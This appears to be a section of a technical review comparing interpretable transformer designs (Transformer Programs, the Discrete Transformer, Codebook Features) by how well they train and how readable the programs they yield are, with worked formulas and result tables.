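In the counting task, readable code helped Lee and colleagues explain an error. One program answered every sampled test string correctly, but when they gave it seven copies of the symbol 4, it answered six. The code showed that the program had counted seven, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had the answer seven. The researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, which then answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly. This exhaustive test uses only a network's outputs, so it would also work on an ordinary transformer.

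Longer programs were harder to explain. Lee and colleagues examined two programs that list symbols by frequency, each with 96 heads and MLPs and more than 2,000 lines. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but one program gave 4, 4, 1. It counted the 4s correctly, but the final weights used that count in a way that favoured a second 4 over the 3. The researchers could trace this error, but even with the full code they couldn't work out the whole ranking algorithm.

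### From mixtures to choices

Gradient descent can't adjust a choice that is either made or not made. During training, a Transformer Program therefore uses a mixture of the options for each choice, with weights

$$p_i=\frac{\exp((\phi_i+g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\phi_j+g_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\phi_i$ is a learned score, $g_i$ is random noise and τ is a temperature that falls from 3 to 0.01. Without the noise, two options whose scores differ by 1 would start with weights of 58 and 42 per cent. By the end, one would have practically all the weight.

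This way of training seems to be the main obstacle. Friedman and colleagues studied string reversal, which a two-layer program with one head per layer can solve. Trained from random starting values on strings of up to 16 symbols, the network got only 23 to 24 per cent of symbols right. When they set by hand which variables each part reads and which keys each head matches, and trained the rest, accuracy rose to between 81 and 99.9 per cent in three runs. When they left only the second head's matching rule to be learned, accuracy was between 18.5 and 40.3 per cent.

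They write that training fails if any single component of either head is left random. In their results, however, accuracy stayed between 78 and 99 per cent when only the first head's matching rule was random. Still, training rarely found a correct program, even though one was available.

Lee and colleagues found that accuracy also fell when the mixtures were turned into choices. Partway through training, one network answered 90.5 per cent of addition problems entirely correctly, but the program extracted from it then got only 14.2 per cent right, so the network must have relied on the mixtures. Training until the choices were sharp raised the score to only 56.1 per cent. On another task, all five networks scored above 99.8 per cent while they still used mixtures, but their final scores ranged from 32 to 100 per cent, and only one kept its perfect score.

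More capacity didn't reliably help. Lee and colleagues wrote correct six-layer programs for both bracket tasks by hand, but the best trained six-layer networks got 97.6 per cent of strings right with one bracket type and 96.5 per cent with two. (The hand-written programs also need large enough tables, so having the same number of layers doesn't guarantee that the trained networks could represent them.)

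Lai-Dang, Kang and Son tried to improve the training in *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (2025). Their method mixes the softmax weights above with weights from *sparsemax*, a similar function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero. As Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, describe it, the weights are

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{soft}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{sparse}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\tau_1-\tau}{\tau_1-\tau_2},$$

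where τ₁ is the starting temperature and τ₂ the final one. The share of sparsemax rises from 0 to 1, which is meant to encourage exploration first and firm choices later. The change isn't as gradual as it sounds. If the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 by a constant factor per step, it is already 1 halfway through training, and sparsemax then has 91 per cent of the weight.

Lee and colleagues built their own version of this method, which also included Lai-Dang and colleagues' changes to the attention heads. On the task of listing symbols by frequency, it got 65.0 per cent of labels right on average, compared with 81.8 per cent for the original training. All five of its runs scored lower than all five runs with the original training. This is evidence that the gains don't carry over easily, but a difference between the two implementations could also explain the lower scores.

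### Separating movement from arithmetic

Zhang and colleagues' own design, the *Discrete Transformer*, separates the work of attention heads and MLPs more strictly. Every variable is a single number. Attention heads only copy numbers from other positions, one per head, and small MLPs do all the arithmetic, usually taking two numbers and returning one. A final layer outputs a weighted sum of the variables. Training uses Lai-Dang and colleagues' mixture.

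This network needs further analysis before it can be converted into a program. The researchers check whether each head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window. They record each MLP's inputs and outputs and use *symbolic regression* to search automatically for a formula that fits them. They then work backwards from the output and drop any variable with a very small final weight.

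For the parity of the last two bits, this procedure gives

$$x_t+x_{t-1}-2x_tx_{t-1},$$

which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The extracted programs were completely accurate on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Zhang and colleagues compare these results with MIPS, a method that Michaud and colleagues designed for recurrent networks, which was completely accurate on 21 of the 24. They don't compare the accuracy of their design with that of an ordinary transformer.

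One of the 20 tasks is running Parity, where the network gives the parity after each symbol. On tasks that require tracking a state, the network reads its previous answers as well as the input. On Parity, the previous answer is the previous state, so the network has to learn only how to make one transition, as when a model writes out its states in chain of thought. This helps explain how a one-layer network solved the task, which would be surprising if it had to compute every answer from the input alone.

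The published program for addition modulo three works in this way. Ten input numbers come first, followed by the answers so far. At the latest answer, a head copies the number nine places back, which is the next one to add. If s is the sum of these two numbers, merging and rounding the terms of the extracted program gives

$$0.90+0.155s-\frac{0.66}{s+0.59}-\frac{0.56}{s-2.53}.$$

| s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
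|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.00 | 1.01 | 2.01 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| s modulo 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

After rounding, the formula is correct for every state and every input from 0 to 2. It is therefore an exact transition function for the three-state automaton, but few readers would recognise it as addition modulo three. It also does not compute remainders in general, since at s = 5 it gives 1.33 instead of 2. A table of the nine transitions would be easier to read.

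The Discrete Transformer reached 98 per cent accuracy on checking for balanced brackets, one of the four tasks it didn't fully solve. The answer is only yes or no, so the nesting depth can't be worked out from previous answers, which may explain the difference from Parity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that passing a state along inside the network may require more layers as the string grows.

The narrow MLPs can also hurt performance. On the parity of the last three bits, a network whose MLPs take two numbers failed, while one whose MLPs take three succeeded. Two steps in successive layers, each with two inputs, should have been enough, so training probably missed a solution that the design allows.

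Larger networks also produce longer programs, because several parts learn the same operation. With four layers, four heads and four MLPs per layer, the program for adding the last two numbers had 78 lines. A penalty on the final weights cut it to 22 lines with hardly any loss of accuracy. Slower annealing also helped larger networks, but these tasks are all less demanding than the ones on which Lee and colleagues saw accuracy collapse.

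### A codebook of states

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) restricts a transformer's activations without changing the form of its attention heads or MLPs. It starts with a trained transformer and attaches a *codebook*, a list of learned vectors called *codes*, to the output of each attention head or MLP. The network replaces each output with the sum of the k codes closest to it in direction. Training then continues so that the network adapts to the codebooks. Clustering, by contrast, leaves the trained network unchanged.

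If k is 1, each codebook selects one code from a finite list, but the network as a whole still doesn't have a single state. For example, a four-layer transformer with four heads per layer and a codebook on every head and MLP selects 20 codes at each position.

For their main test, Tamkin and colleagues built a finite-state machine with 100 states. Each state leads to ten others, chosen at random, with equal probability. The network sees each state as two digits, so a run through states 40, 59 and 07 becomes 4, 0, 5, 9, 0, 7. The table shows how often the networks predicted the next digit correctly and how often they generated a valid transition. A state picked at random would be valid 10 per cent of the time. (The number of codes in each codebook also varies between rows.)

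| Codebooks on | Codes used at once (k) | Next digit right | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 46.36 | 96.77 |
| attention heads | 1 | 46.33 | 96.39 |
| heads and MLPs | 1 | 45.27 | 63.65 |
| heads and MLPs | 4 | 46.04 | 76.32 |
| heads and MLPs | 16 | 46.32 | 91.53 |
| heads and MLPs | 128 | 46.38 | 95.82 |

The rest of their analysis uses the network in the third row, which is the easiest to read in full but the least accurate. Its next-digit score does not reflect most of the lost accuracy, because the machine moves at random, so even a perfect network would often guess wrong. With 16 or 128 codes at once, the network recovers most of its accuracy, but a state may then correspond to a combination of codes.

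In the last three MLPs of this network, Tamkin and colleagues found codes that respond to the second digit of one state. When such a code was active, the network was in that state 97.1 per cent of the time on average. The figure for the best single neurons was 70.5 per cent when set to detect the same share of cases. Each MLP has only 128 neurons, so the codes separate states that individual neurons mix together.

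Other codes respond to a state plus the first digit of the next state, and this machine has 686 such combinations. Some of these codes may represent the same automaton state. Suppose 39 is the only state starting with a 3 that can follow either state 18 or state 57. Then the next digit after 1, 8, 3 or after 5, 7, 3 must be 9, and the two prefixes allow exactly the same continuations. By the Myhill-Nerode definition, both prefixes lead to the same state, even if the network has a separate code for each.

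Tamkin and colleagues also replaced the active codes with those for another state. Doing this in the MLPs moved the network's next-digit prediction most of the way to what it should be in the new state. For the codes that include a first digit, the match was almost exact. Replacing the codes in a single MLP, or in all the attention heads, had much less effect, so the information about a state is spread over codes in several layers.

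This is good evidence that the network uses the codes for its next prediction, but the test doesn't require it to keep a running state. The input gives each state as two digits, so the network can discard everything earlier once it has read them. It does have to combine the digits and track where each pair begins, since 14 followed by 05 also contains 40. Parity and D4 would be harder tests because their state depends on the whole prefix and never appears in the input. In those languages, the codebooks of a transformer that counts or composes functions could hold counts or functions instead of states.

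### An explanation or a replacement

The main objection to all these designs is that they don't explain ordinary transformers. A restricted network may learn a different algorithm from an unrestricted one trained on the same data, even if the two are equally accurate. Friedman and colleagues accept this limitation because they aim to build a more interpretable transformer, not to describe an existing one.

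The objection also applies to Codebook Features, because the method starts from an ordinary trained network but then changes its weights. When Tamkin and colleagues fitted codebooks without changing the weights, performance was significantly worse. The network apparently has to reorganise its activations to fit the codes, so the codes describe the network after the change.

If a readable network performs well enough to replace an ordinary one, nobody needs to explain the original. On finding the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, a Transformer Program scored 76.1 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. On sorting questions by topic, it scored 85.6 per cent, compared with the ordinary transformer's 88.6. The networks were small and had a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

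Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to the attention heads of a somewhat larger language model (410 million parameters), with eight codes active per head. This lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next token on Wikipedia text from 50.5 to 46.7 per cent, about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

A replacement doesn't have to be trained. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had a language model write a transformer's weights directly in code, with training forbidden. Claude Opus 5.5 made 26 attempts at 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and every resulting transformer was fully correct on 2,000 new examples. Writing the weights avoids the difficulty of learning discrete choices, but the language model mostly translated algorithms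 it already knew. No such algorithm exists for deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, and on that task its transformer did worse than always giving the most common answer.

For Parity or D4, a readable replacement has little practical use, because the minimal automaton already is one.
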